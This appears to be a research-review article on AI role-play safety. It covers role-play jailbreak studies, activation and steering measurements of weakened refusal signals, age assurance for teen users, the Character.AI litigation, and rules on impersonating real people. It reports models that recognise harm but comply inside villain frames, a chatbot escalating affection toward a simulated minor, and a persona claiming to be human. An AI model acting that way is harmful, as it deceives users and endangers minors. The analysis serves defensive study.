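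Qin and colleagues say in their introduction that in 92% of successful villain jailbreaks, the reasoning trace identified the harm and then justified complying. Their own results don't support that. The figure matches how often Qwen3-32B justified complying across all its villain cases, successful or not, and the average rate for the four models was 73.2%. Qwen3-32B complied in 86% of cases, so if 92% of those traces had noted the harm, at least 79% of all its traces would have noted it, but only 66% did.

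A weaker version of the claim does hold. If 66% of the traces note the risk and 92% justify complying, at least 58% do both. Qwen3-32B didn't comply in 14% of its villain cases, so in at least 44% of them the trace notes the risk and justifies complying, and the answer is harmful. That minimum is well below 92%, but it still makes the failure common.

It is less clear whether the justification causes the harmful answer. In 93.5% of cases, a second judge shown only the traces correctly predicted whether the model would comply. The traces therefore usually match the answers, but they would also match if the model was already going to comply before it wrote any reasons. Llama 3.1 70B wrote no trace, yet its attack success rate was 41 points higher with egoists than with flawed-but-good characters, so a model can fail in this way without writing out a justification. Qin and colleagues also used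 a method called MD-Shield to train a model to reject such justifications.

### Between the request and the answer

Researchers can also look for the same gap in a model's activations, without relying on what the model writes about itself. *HARC* (2026) calculated one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The two directions differ clearly in some layers, and the researchers found a similar structure across five model families. Where the directions are nearly at right angles, a prompt can strongly activate one and barely affect the other. The researchers suspect that some jailbreaks suppress refusal without changing the harm signal.

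Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, tested that idea on role-play with four open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen3-14B). They wrote a harmless counterpart to each of 920 harmful requests, with the same topic, grammar and requested format. They gave the models both versions, first plain and then inside each of four role-play frames.

The models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the harmful requests without a frame, depending on the model and the set of requests, and between 0% and 10.4% with one, averaged over the four frames. In three of the models, the plain prompts came with a short standard system message and the framed prompts did not, which could explain part of the drop. But in a separate experiment that treated the system message the same way throughout, average refusal in three of the models still fell from 78.0% to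 4.4%, so the missing message can't be the main cause.

To see what changed inside, Chowdhury and colleagues recorded activations at two places: over the words of the request, and at the marker that opens the model's reply, which is the last thing it processes before writing. At each place they averaged the activations for the harmful requests and subtracted the average for the harmless ones. The result, r, is the model's internal difference between harmful and harmless when there is no frame. They calculated the same difference inside a frame, δ, and measured how much of the original remained:

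ρ = (δ · r) / (r · r)

The dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results. A score of 1 means the difference is as strong as before along its original direction, and 0 means none of it remains along that direction. Real activations have thousands of entries, but if r were just (3, 4) and δ were (0.3, 0.4), the score would be 2.5 / 25 = 0.1.

When a frame turned a refusal into an answer, the score at the request stayed between 0.75 and 0.80 in the later layers, but the score at the start of the reply was only 0.09 to 0.14. When the model still refused inside the frame, the score at the start of the reply was 0.26 to 0.30. These figures come from one of the two sets of requests, and the other showed the same pattern. They exclude Qwen3-14B, which never refused inside a frame and so offers no comparison. Chowdhury and colleagues call this pattern safety-relay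 attenuation, meaning that the model detects the harm but less of that signal reaches the start of the reply.

The score at the request is high partly because these models process text from left to right. Part of each frame came after the request, so that part could not affect the activations there. The lower score at the start of the reply is more informative. At that point, the signal had dropped by about 70% even when the model still refused, so a fairly small remaining difference separates a refusal from a harmful answer.

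The formula also measures the signal only along its original direction, so a drop could mean that the signal changed direction rather than weakened. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* reports that refusal takes a different internal direction in different tasks. Chowdhury and colleagues measured the size of the difference separately and found that it had shrunk to between 17% and 29% of its original size in those three models. The direction had also changed, but most of the loss came from weakening.

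### Putting the signal back

To test whether the weaker signal helps cause the harmful answers or only accompanies them, the researchers added the missing part back at the start of the reply, without changing the prompt. They replaced the activation there, h, with h + α(r − δ), where α sets the strength of the change. With the best settings, Llama again refused 100% of the requests that a frame had got it to answer, for all four frames. Removing the original signal from plain harmful requests stopped refusals for up to 96.8% of them.

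The signal therefore influences refusal, but the 100% figure is a best case because the researchers chose the settings on the same requests they had used to calculate the direction. The gain for Qwen3-14B also ranged from 0.2 to 100 percentage points, depending on the frame.

In a related edit, Chowdhury and colleagues reversed the average change that the story part of a frame makes to the model's activations. Harmful answers became rarer, but refusals of harmless requests rose by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. In one Gemma test, the framed model gave useful help on only 9% of the harmless requests before the edit. After the edit, it refused nearly all of them, although over 40% of its replies still included something useful.

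A narrower change did better. In Llama, the researchers replaced the output of three attention heads, small components that carry information between tokens, with their output from the same request without the story. Harmful answers fell by 56.2 points, while refusals of harmless requests changed by less than half a point. The drawback as a product defence is that someone has to know which part of a prompt is the story and run the model a second time without it. Further tests failed to show the route by which these heads affect the answer, so the "relay" describes a pattern whose mechanism has not yet been traced.

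The frames had several parts, including a role and a story. Any single part raised the rate of harmful answers by only 4 to 13 percentage points on average across three models, but a complete frame raised it from 13.9% to 80.2%. A filter that looks for only one part will therefore miss much of what makes a frame effective.

The pattern may extend beyond small models. Llama 3.1 70B showed it too, though the only frame tested on it was much less effective, raising the rate of harmful answers from 2.5% to 34.2%. Letting Qwen3-14B reason before replying hardly helped, and it still answered about 90% of the framed harmful requests. These rates depend on automated labels, many of which the judge marked as uncertain, and no humans have independently checked the final labels.

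### Do the two studies describe the same failure?

Both studies found that models can recognise harm and still answer, but only Qin and colleagues can show this for individual requests. Each trace belongs to one request, so they could count how often a model noted the risk. Three of the four models did not note it in over a third of villain cases. Chowdhury and colleagues averaged activations over groups of requests, so their scores show that the models distinguished harmful from harmless requests in general, but not that they recognised any particular request as harmful.

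The timing is some evidence against the idea that written excuses cause the failure. When Qwen3-14B reasoned before answering, the researchers measured the signal at the start of the reply, before the reasoning trace began, and it had already fallen below 0.1. If the weak signal is what allows the harmful answer, the argument about loyalty to the role may be text that a model tends to write once refusal has become unlikely. But the model could still change course during a long trace, and neither study edited the traces to see whether the answers would change.

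The persona's moral character had the largest effect in MD-Trace, but none of the frames in the activation study compared a good character with a bad one. A next experiment could measure the signal at the start of the reply for both. If the two accounts describe the same failure, the signal should stay strong when a model plays Hermione Granger and weaken when it plays the Joker.

A third explanation is that a role can weaken refusals by displacing the safety-trained Assistant persona. Lu and colleagues found that some roles do displace it. But in most models, playing a hero strengthened refusals, so the new character's values seem to matter at least as much as the loss of the Assistant persona, although heroes may simply be closer to the Assistant than villains are.

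Defenders can help these models more by strengthening the link between recognising harm and refusing than by adding examples of what is harmful. Another option is a separate system that acts when the model recognises harm but doesn't refuse.

### What developers report for newer models

Ready-made role-play prompts are much less effective against newer models, but a sympathetic framing can still weaken a refusal. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, found that fixed templates, including role-play, succeeded at most 0.2% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Persuasive rewording succeeded 3.0% of the time against Opus 4.8, 0.4% against Fable 5, and 7.6% against the later Fable 5.1.

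In July 2026, Anthropic reported a similar pattern in its own tests. Claude Opus 5's failures in several areas were concentrated in requests that users presented as a mock-up, fiction or role-play. The model was then more willing to produce content that it might have declined if the harmful intent had been clearer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, a safety report released with the model in September, describes the model as somewhat more willing than its predecessor to speak as an extremist when the user presented this as an academic or historical exercise. In long conversations, it also sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. Reviewers didn't find these problems widespread, and the model still declined to provide the most dangerous practical steps.

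The same document shows how much a system prompt can help. On single harmful requests of every kind, not just role-play, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly 94.67% of the time with no system prompt and 99.53% of the time with the one Anthropic uses in its own chat product. Failures fell from about 1 in 19 to about 1 in 200, while refusals of harmless requests rose only from 0% to 0.34%. An operator building a character app replaces that prompt with its own and may lose the protection without noticing.

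Many of the failures without a system prompt didn't involve fiction, but they resembled the gap in the role-play studies. The model refused the explicit request and then gave related practical detail, often while trying to reduce harm. Anthropic grades such answers strictly, and many of them also discouraged what the user was planning. But a model can recognise a risk, and even state a refusal, and still give the information.

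OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company credits new training techniques and says Astra also holds up better over longer interactions. The tests cover jailbreaks in general, so it is unknown what share of the 8.5% of requests that Astra didn't refuse used role-play.

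## How should age limit what a model will play?

Most persona constraints apply equally to every user. Captain Marr should keep the explosive's formula from both a chemistry professor and a fourteen-year-old. Romance is different because a scene that suits an adult may be wrong for a minor, and the model usually can't tell which of them is typing.

### Three different ages

People often confuse the three ages a role-play can involve: the user's real age, the age the user claims in the story, and the age of the model's character. None of them determines the others. For example, a forty-year-old user may write as a sixteen-year-old cabin boy, or a fifteen-year-old as a thirty-year-old naval officer, while the model's character, Marr, is fifty-one in both stories.

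The user's real age decides which protections they should get, such as OpenAI's rule against immersive sexualised or violent role-play with users aged 13 to 17. The characters' ages decide whether a romantic scene involves a minor. A forty-year-old can therefore use everything in an adult app except a romance between, for example, a captain and an underage cabin boy. If a fifteen-year-old is role-playing a romance between adult characters, the model should still drop the romance if it learns the user's age.

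A model can mistake a character's age for the user's, in which case it will treat a novelist writing about a boarding school as a pupil. It can also mistake a user's real remarks for dialogue and may then overlook evidence that the user is a minor, such as a mention of stopping to finish ninth-grade homework. The signs that help with exit rules, such as whether a remark is in the story's voice, also help here.

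### A limit that no story lifts

Sexual content involving minors is off limits in every persona. OpenAI puts this among the rules that no operator or user can override. Anthropic's constitution lists child sexual abuse material among its absolute prohibitions, and the company's usage policy also bans sexualising minors in fiction and role-play. The law varies by country. In the United States, a federal ban on obscene images of minors applies even when the child in the picture doesn't exist, and Canada's criminal law also covers some written material.

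The rule against sexual content involving minors also applies to fiction and role-play, because it forbids the text itself, and a story or an assigned role produces exactly the same text. A story can make other dark material acceptable, since a murder scene kills nobody and needn't help a murderer. The model also can't check whether a fictional child is based on a real one, or whether the user plans to show the text to a child to make abuse seem normal.

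Some users respond to a refusal by giving the character a new, adult age. This doesn't lift the limit, because the rest of the character stays the same, and anyone could get around the limit if changing the age were enough. The model should go by everything the conversation has established about the character, and by the source if the character comes from a book or a show. If these conflict with the new age, the model should treat the character as a minor. This will occasionally frustrate an honest writer, such as one whose saga follows someone from childhood to their wedding. That writer loses little, since the model can still write the wedding without a sexual scene.

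### The characters people make

None of this bans child characters, who are common in fiction and in role-play apps. On Character.AI, users write characters for other people to talk to. For *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) collected the text that defines 5.76 million of these characters, then analysed 1,468 of the most popular and a random sample of 1,000.

Only 344 of the popular descriptions state an age. Of those, 21% include a character aged 13 to 17, and 4% include one under 13. In the random sample, 157 descriptions state an age, and the figures are 28% and 4%. Between 4% and 5% of all descriptions in each group explicitly include a character aged 13 to 17. The true share is probably higher, because a description can imply an age without stating it, and a fifth of the popular characters have a school setting.

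These counts don't show how many of the young characters were meant for romance. Intimate relationships appear in 63% of the popular descriptions, but that figure covers characters of every age. The researchers found some descriptions that paired a minor with an adult. They also reported one character whose description called it a pedophile, and it was still on the site several months later. They studied what creators wrote, so they can't tell how the characters behaved in conversation.

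Kieserman and colleagues take the many young characters and school settings as a sign that the app's users were young. This confuses the character's age with the user's, since plenty of adults write about schools. Their better evidence comes from Reddit, where people who worried about how much they used the app often mentioned classes, homework or tests.

The Reddit posts also show why an operator can't please everyone with one setting. Some users were upset when a character turned sexual uninvited, even in scenes between parents and children. Far more complained that the characters were not sexual enough, and some traded ways around the filters.

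### What parents and experts would allow

Adults disagree about whether teenagers should have any romantic role-play. In *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025) showed parents and developmental psychology experts excerpts from real Character.AI conversations donated by users aged 13 to 21. Twelve participants would accept romantic role-play for minors under certain conditions, and six rejected it. Experts leaned towards acceptance, while parents split about evenly. The figures for parents are only a rough guide, because they add up to nine and the main study had eight parents.

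Those who accepted romantic role-play for teenagers compared it to teen romance novels and fan fiction. They thought a teenager could rehearse awkward conversations without hurting anyone, and a few parents considered it safer than experimenting in real life. Many would allow crushes and flirting at 12 or 13 but leave kissing to older teens, and some would not allow kissing until 18. There was strong agreement that explicit sexual content is wrong for every minor.

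The six participants who rejected romance worried that teenagers would learn nothing about handling conflict with a partner from a character who always agrees. They also feared that intense, private exchanges with a "safe" character would make teenagers less alarmed by the same approach from a real predator. They worried about dependence too, as did some participants who accepted romance.

Participants considered the character's age separately from the user's. An adult character courting a teenager troubled them even without explicit content, because it could make the same attention from a real adult seem normal. One participant described a character that claimed to be 14 but talked like an adult grooming a child. A character's stated age is therefore weak protection for a young user and a weak reason to lift a limit.

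Giving the character the teenager's own age avoids the age gap, but the scene then has two minors in it. The rule against sexual role-play with a minor is absolute whatever the character's age, so the dispute is about mild romance. Many of the parents and experts Yu and colleagues interviewed would judge that by the teenager's maturity, who escalates the scene and how many hours a day it takes up. A model can detect who escalates fairly well but can hardly assess maturity or daily hours, which is a decent argument for a simpler and stricter rule. However, the study interviewed only adults, and teenagers might draw the line elsewhere.

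### Telling a model that the user is a teenager

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots behave better when a system prompt tells them the user's age. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios about teenagers aged 13 to 17, covering urgent dangers, health advice and attachment to the chatbot. A language model played the teenager in conversations of up to 20 exchanges with each of 18 chatbots.

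The researchers built matched versions of each scenario. When a chatbot offered outside help, for example, they copied the conversation and continued it twice, once with the teenager accepting and once with the teenager declining, to see how much the reply mattered. The test had 983 versions in all and produced 32,555 conversations. About half used the teen-aware prompt, which gave the user's age range and told the chatbot to avoid romantic role-play and emotional dependence, to explain that it wasn't human, and to direct a teenager in immediate danger to emergency or crisis support.

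An LLM judge scored the conversations against 22 safety criteria. A chatbot failed a criterion if it failed in any version of the scenario, so the failure rates below are higher than the share of individual conversations with a failure.

| Criterion | Failed without the prompt | Failed with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria together | 43.3% | 24.9% |
| No romantic or sexual relationship with the user | 26% | 5% |
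| Discourage emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| No help with dangerous substance use | 56% | 22% |
| Recognise indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |

The prompt helped most with behaviour it named, and an operator can apparently switch off most romance with a paragraph of instructions. Even for named behaviour, though, the improvement was often partial. On emotional dependence, for example, the share of replies that only partly met the standard rose from 42% to 67%. The prompt did nothing for indirect suicide risk, probably because nobody had spelled out the danger and the chatbots had to notice for themselves that a teenager needed the role-play to stop.

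Pressure from the user weakened the limits. Without the prompt, failures on emotional dependence were 17.6 percentage points more common when the teenager turned down outside help than when they accepted it, but with the prompt the difference was only 1.6 points. In one conversation without the prompt, a simulated fourteen-year-old asked GPT-5.6 Luna to say that it loved them. It declined several times, then offered the words as pretend, and some messages later said them without calling them pretend.

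The reasoning traces from nine of the chatbots show a pattern similar to what Qin and colleagues found with villains. When a trace mentioned a risk but didn't include a plan for everything the situation called for, 58% of replies failed, not much better than the 66% when the trace didn't mention the risk. When the trace included a plan for every required step, 14% failed, though those cases may also have been easier.

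Mock and colleagues tested general-purpose chatbots, and a companion app whose characters are meant to flirt could do much worse. The study used simulated teenagers, and no real teenagers took part or checked whether the simulations were realistic. The judge matched the majority of clinicians on 91% of ratings, but most of those ratings were about whether a criterion applied, and agreement on the quality of replies was weaker.

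### How an operator learns a user's age

The teen-aware prompt works only if the operator knows which users are teenagers. Methods for determining this are called age assurance, and operators use three main ones.

With age declaration, the user enters a date of birth. This costs little and collects little data, but a child can easily get past it by entering an earlier date. Its error rate depends on how many users lie, which the operator can't observe.

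Age prediction estimates a user's age from a selfie or from how they use their account. OpenAI began rolling out account-based prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026, using signals such as the age of the account and the times of day when it is active. Published error rates are easier to find for face-based estimators. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested six of them. On a large set of visa photographs, the most accurate was off by 3.1 years on average, compared with 4.3 years for the best one a decade earlier. Errors were usually larger for women's faces.

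An age estimate with an average error of three years can usually tell a child of ten from an adult of forty, but it is unreliable around the eighteenth birthday. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on the true age, with an average error of 3.1 years, someone who has just turned 17 would be estimated at 18 or older about 40% of the time. An operator can cut that to about 2% by requiring an estimated age of at least 25, but about 85% of people who have just turned 21 would then fail and need another way to prove their age.

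The usual alternative is a document check, which compares an identity document with a live photo of the user. It can establish an exact date of birth, but a teenager may borrow a sibling's card, and some adults have no suitable document. Users must also reveal their legal identity to a company that may hold their most private conversations.

### What a 5% error rate does

A hypothetical app has a million users, of whom 100,000 are minors. Its age check misclassifies 5% of adults and 5% of minors.

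| | Treated as adults | Treated as minors |
|---|---|---|
| 900,000 adults | 855,000 | 45,000 |
| 100,000 minors | 5,000 | 95,000 |

The check catches 95,000 minors and lets 5,000 into the adult service. It also restricts 45,000 adults, so almost a third of the people in the teen service are adults. If only 10,000 of the million were minors, the same error rate would restrict 49,500 adults to catch 9,500 minors, and 84% of the people in the teen service would be adults. The restriction would then be much harder to justify to those adults.

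Most operators would let the 45,000 adults appeal, for example with a document check, but minors can appeal too. If 5% of the 95,000 restricted minors got through with a borrowed ID card, another 4,750 would enter the adult service, nearly doubling the number of minors there. An operator who reports only the first error rate would miss this increase.

In SAFE-Teen, the failure rate on romantic and sexual boundaries is 5% with the teen-aware prompt and 26% without it. If 95% of minors get that prompt, the average failure rate is about 6% (0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 26%). If the operator relies on declared birthdays and half the minors lie, the average is 15.5%. These rough estimates are based on difficult simulated scenarios, so they show the value of a better age check but don't predict how many teenagers would be harmed.

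An operator could also avoid the problem by giving everyone the teen version. This would make little difference to people using a homework tutor, but adults who came to an app for romance would probably leave it, perhaps for one with no age check.

### The Character.AI case

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Garcia alleged that he died by suicide as a result of extensive and intimate conversations with the app's characters (Dupré, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, 2026). The company argued that its users have a free-speech right to receive what a generative AI produces, and in June 2025 it sought an immediate appeal on that point (MLex, *Character Technologies seeks appeal on question of users' rights*, 2025). The parties later settled, so no trial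 established whether the characters contributed to the death.

In late October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18, and the change took effect in November. Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that the company called its steps extraordinary and in many respects more conservative than those of its peers.

Kentucky sued Character.AI on January 8, 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes the suit as the first chatbot harm case from a state. The complaint alleged that children could get around the new restriction by entering a false birthday. It also alleged that Stories, a feature the company still offered to minors, let them set up romantic and violent scenes between characters. The company told The Record that it was disappointed the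 state had sued after months of talks.

In October 2026, passages that Kentucky had first kept redacted in its pending lawsuit against Character.ai became public. They describe conversations from 2025 in which characters allegedly encouraged users to starve or injure themselves. Kentucky alleges that some of the users were children but doesn't give the ages of the people in its examples, according to *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026). Oberoi tried to reproduce the behaviour and couldn't, though by then the company had added safeguards.

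Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, and two days later 40 attorneys general asked the court to protect children and other users in any sale. Several states had begun investigating after Garcia's lawsuit. *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), from the Illinois Attorney General, reports that investigators identified potential violations of consumer protection and privacy law, which is not a court finding. In the filing, the states also raised the issue of characters that present themselves as doctors and therapists. They argued that the limits for under-18s were voluntary and incomplete, and that a buyer could reverse them.

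The later dispute was mostly about data. The states counted more than 21 million US accounts in the proposed sale, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. On December 2 the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the winning bidder for the app, at over $32 million. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) says that no accounts or data of under-18 users will go to the buyer. The court still has to approve the sale, and a hearing is scheduled for December 7 and 8. Presumably the company can exclude only the minors it knows about, so the account and chat history of a fourteen-year-old who registered as an adult would still go to the buyer.

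### Laws on companion chatbots

New York and California both have laws written for companion chatbots. These laws apply to whoever runs the service, so a new owner would still have to follow them, even though it could drop the previous owner's policies.

New York's law took effect in November 2025 and covers users of every age. It requires operators to have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and to tell users that they aren't talking to a human at the start of a session and at least every three hours after that.

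California's SB 243, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires chatbot operators to have a procedure for handling suicidal thoughts and self-harm. Operators must also tell users they know to be minors that they are talking to an AI and, by default, remind them at least every three hours to take a break. They must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for these users or telling them to engage in sexual conduct. People injured by a violation can sue for damages.

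SB 243 is narrower than the companies' own rules, since it doesn't ban romantic role-play with minors. Its extra protections for minors apply only when the operator knows the user is a minor, which gives operators some reason not to check ages closely. If a fifteen-year-old registers as thirty and nothing else reveals their age, the operator owes them only what it owes an adult.

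## When may a model speak as a real person?

Age limits mainly protect the user, but a persona modelled on a real person can also harm someone outside the conversation. Captain Marr is fictional and has no reputation or family to hurt, so her operator can make her a liar or a drunk. If the operator replaced her with a living sea captain, or a user replaced her with a former boss, the same scenes could humiliate someone who never agreed to take part and may never find out.

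Banning all such personas would go too far, though. Teachers want their students to interview simulated historical figures, and satirists have long written invented speech for politicians.

### Who can be harmed, and what a label does about it

| Use | Who can be harmed | Does a label help? |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching with a historical figure | Students who take invented lines for history | Partly, since it doesn't show which lines are invented |
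| Parody of a public figure | The figure, and anyone who takes the joke for a quotation | Mostly, as long as it stays attached |
| Simulating a consenting person | Users who trust the replica too much, and the person if it misrepresents them | It helps users, but the person also needs control over the content |
| Imitating a private individual | The individual, and friends or relatives whom the imitation fools | Very little |
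| Reviving someone who has died | The family, and a mourner who comes to depend on it | Very little, because the mourner already knows |
| Sexual impersonation | The person portrayed | No |
| Fraud | The victim, and the person whose name the fraudster uses | No, because a fraudster leaves it off |

A label such as "parody" helps prevent deception. Readers who know that a program wrote a senator's lines won't hold the senator responsible for them. But the label doesn't help someone who objects to the portrayal itself. An actor whose name and body appear in a sexual scene is humiliated even if every reader knows the scene is fake.

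Labels also get lost. A screenshot of a single reply usually shows the name and the words but not the notice at the top of the page.

A model that speaks as a historical figure can mislead students about what is known, even though teaching looks like the safest use. Grace O'Malley, an Irish sea captain who died around 1603, left few recorded words, so a model playing her has to invent nearly everything it says. A notice that the speaker is an AI doesn't show students which parts rest on evidence. The model would help students more if it could pause to separate the historical record from guesswork.

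### Celebrity characters on Meta's platforms

The best-documented case involves Meta, which lets users build chatbots and share them on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. In August 2025, Reuters' *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission* described dozens of characters that used the names and likenesses of stars such as Swift, Scarlett Johansson and Selena Gomez. Users made many of them, but a Meta employee made at least three, including two Swift "parodies". During several weeks of testing, the characters often insisted they were the real people, and they routinely made sexual advances. The employee's Swift chatbots invited a tester to the singer's home in Nashville. Another character, modelled on a 16-year-old actor, produced a lifelike shirtless picture of him.

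Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the tools should not have made intimate images of the adults or any pictures of child celebrities. He blamed the lingerie images on poor enforcement of the company's policies. Meta's rules prohibited "direct impersonation", but Stone said celebrity characters were acceptable if the company had labelled them as parodies. He said the employee's chatbots were product tests, although their counters showed more than 10 million interactions in total. Meta deleted about a dozen of the celebrity characters shortly before the story appeared and would not comment on why.

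A parody label does little when a character claims to be the real Taylor Swift, because the character contradicts the label in every reply. The label also doesn't prevent stalking. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, who leads the performers' union SAG-AFTRA, pointed out that stars already attract obsessive people and that a chatbot with a star's face and words could make this worse.

The celebrity's consent doesn't necessarily protect the user either. Reuters also reported that a Meta chatbot invited a 76-year-old man with cognitive difficulties to visit it in New York, and he died after a fall on the journey. The chatbot was a variant of a persona that Meta had created with Kendall Jenner.

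### Words the person never said

A chatbot can misuse someone's identity without imitating their face or voice. In August 2025 the writing-software company Grammarly launched Expert Review, which gave subscribers paying $12 a month AI-generated feedback on their writing under the names of real people, including Stephen King, Neil deGrasse Tyson and dozens of working journalists. According to Schneider's *Grammarly Suit Flags Right Of Publicity As Key AI Issue*, none of them had agreed to this. Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* adds that some of the academics named were dead.

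Grammarly's parent company, Superhuman, at first defended the feature. In a statement reported in thehuman2ai's *Grammarly faces class action over AI expert review feature* (2026), it said that the experts' published works were publicly available and that the mentions were for educational purposes. After further complaints, ClaimDepot reports, chief executive Shishir Mehrotra said the company would disable the feature and redesign it to give experts more control. On March 11, 2026, the journalist Julia Angwin filed a class action. The complaint, as quoted in *Grammarly Lawsuit Alleges Software Uses Names of Journalists, Authors*, accuses the company of using the experts' published work to produce advice "that these experts did not give". According to the Authors Guild, Angwin called one of the tool's suggestions a deception that could end a journalist's career.

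False attribution gets worse as imitation improves, because readers are less likely to notice the fake. Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures*, had models answer questions from a British televised debate programme in the style of the people who had appeared on it. A cross-section of the British public judged the imitations more authentic and more relevant than the real answers. Models can also imitate private people. In *IMPersona* (2025), participants chatted for three minutes with a partner that might be a model imitating someone they knew, and the imitation fooled even some family members.

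Persona fidelity therefore carries a risk when the character is real, because a convincing imitation of a living politician makes readers believe the politician said what the model made up. With a fictional character like Captain Marr, the operator wants the model to say new things in a convincing voice.

A person's consent to a replica doesn't make what it says accurate. In 2023 Meta paid celebrities to use their faces for a set of AI characters with other names. When Fortune (2023) asked Bru, the character with the footballer Tom Brady's face, about snacks from Brady's own TB12 line, it seemed not to recognize TB12 and replied that it preferred pizza and wings. Meta responded that the celebrities were like actors playing AIs and that the resemblance was mostly physical. That is a fair answer for a character called Bru, but it would not work for one called Tom Brady. Someone who licenses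 a replica under their own name should be able to correct or withdraw it.

### People who have died

In October 2024 Drew Crecente discovered a Character.AI chatbot that used the name and yearbook photograph of his daughter Jennifer, whose former boyfriend had murdered her in 2006. The company removed the chatbot and said that its terms forbid impersonation. Later that month the BBC reported on Character.AI chatbots imitating two British teenagers: Molly Russell, who had taken her own life at 14, and Brianna Ghey, who was murdered at 16 by two other teenagers. Character.AI told the BBC that it deleted these chatbots once it learned of them, and that it moderates characters proactively and in response to reports.

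In these cases the harm falls on the families, and a disclaimer would have prevented almost none of it. A widow who asks a model to write as her late husband is in a different position, because she is both the user and the bereaved. His children may still object, and he can't say what he would have wanted. The operator of such a service could at least ask people to record their wishes while they are alive.

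Time reduces this harm. Meta's rules for user-made characters barred anyone who had died within the past 100 years, a rough proxy for whether anyone alive remembers them. The rule allows Grace O'Malley and excludes Jennifer Crecente, but it also excludes Churchill and Martin Luther King, whom history teachers would probably want most. A character based on someone long dead can still mislead users. On November 7, 2026, Character.AI's Oscar Wilde answered "Are you human?" with "I am quite human, I assure you", according to Phillips in *The Ticker Tape*. When a user sincerely asks that question, the model should end the role-play and answer truthfully.

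### What the companies allow

Three large developers forbid impersonation in their rules for users: Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) and Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024). Character platforms also have their own rules. This section takes Meta's from ARPU's *Meta's AI Chatbot Tool Abused to Create Bots Depicting Hitler, Jesus*, which reported them in early 2025, and Character.AI's from ConductAtlas' *Impersonation Prohibition*, as archived in May 2026. Two smaller role-play platforms, JanitorAI and Cantina, have more specific rules. JanitorAI's are in its *Harassment* guidelines, and Cantina's are in the bot rules on the same page as its *Non-consensual Intimate Media Policy*.

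| Company | What it forbids | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Impersonating real people to mislead an audience or falsely attribute content | Clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction |
| OpenAI | Impersonation, and using a likeness without consent in ways that could confuse authenticity | Uses that nobody would mistake for the real person, apparently |
| Google | Impersonating anyone, living or dead, without disclosure and in order to deceive | Possible exceptions for education, documentary, science and art |
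| Meta's AI Studio | Real people without their consent, and anyone dead for less than 100 years | Characters labelled as parody, according to Stone |
| Character.AI | Impersonating public or private people | Permission, or "permissible contexts", which it doesn't define |
| JanitorAI | Private individuals, influencers and streamers, even under altered names | Widely recognised celebrities |
| Cantina | Impersonating real people without express consent | Parody, if the name, description or behaviour makes it clear |

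The developers' rules mostly depend on whether somebody is being deceived, while the platforms' rules also depend on who is being imitated. If a user builds a clearly labelled imitation of an ex-girlfriend, the impersonation rules at Anthropic and Google might not cover it, although their harassment or privacy rules could. JanitorAI bans it outright, even with a disclaimer or fictional framing. That seems the better rule for private people, because their main complaint is rarely that somebody mistook the chatbot for them.

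JanitorAI is much looser about film stars than about streamers, and it doesn't explain why. One possible reason is that fans can reach and harass streamers more easily. Sexual role-play as a film star or streamer who hasn't agreed to it is hard to defend, because fame doesn't imply consent.

Users may still find characters that these rules forbid. Character.AI bans impersonating public figures, yet in October 2026 the Illinois Attorney General still listed celebrity personas among its characters. In early 2025 NBC News found two dozen characters that broke Meta's rules, including Donald Trump, Adolf Hitler and several versions of Jesus. Meta removed the characters NBC had flagged and said it was improving its detection, but ARPU notes that others based on the same figures stayed up.

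### Which laws reach a text chatbot

In the United States, the main protection is the right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their name, image, voice and likeness. *Explaining right of publicity* (Rijo, 2026) counts 35 states that recognised this right by 2020. Copyright, by contrast, concerns copying someone's work. A company could therefore create a Stephen King persona without copying any of his writing and still violate his right of publicity by selling the persona under his name.

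Because these laws protect names, they can apply to a chatbot that produces only text. Angwin's suit relies on two of them. California's Civil Code section 3344 covers the use of a person's name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness in products or advertising, and sections 50 and 51 of New York's Civil Rights Law cover the use of a name for advertising or trade. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024, written with AI voice clones in mind, also protects names. Stanford law professor Mark Lemley told Reuters that California exempts material that creates something entirely new, but that Meta's chatbot characters didn't seem to qualify.

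Angwin, quoted in FlowingData (2026), complains that the right applies only to advertising in some states and only to celebrities in others. It also fits poorly when a model imitates a user's ex-girlfriend, because her name has little commercial value and the user isn't selling anything.

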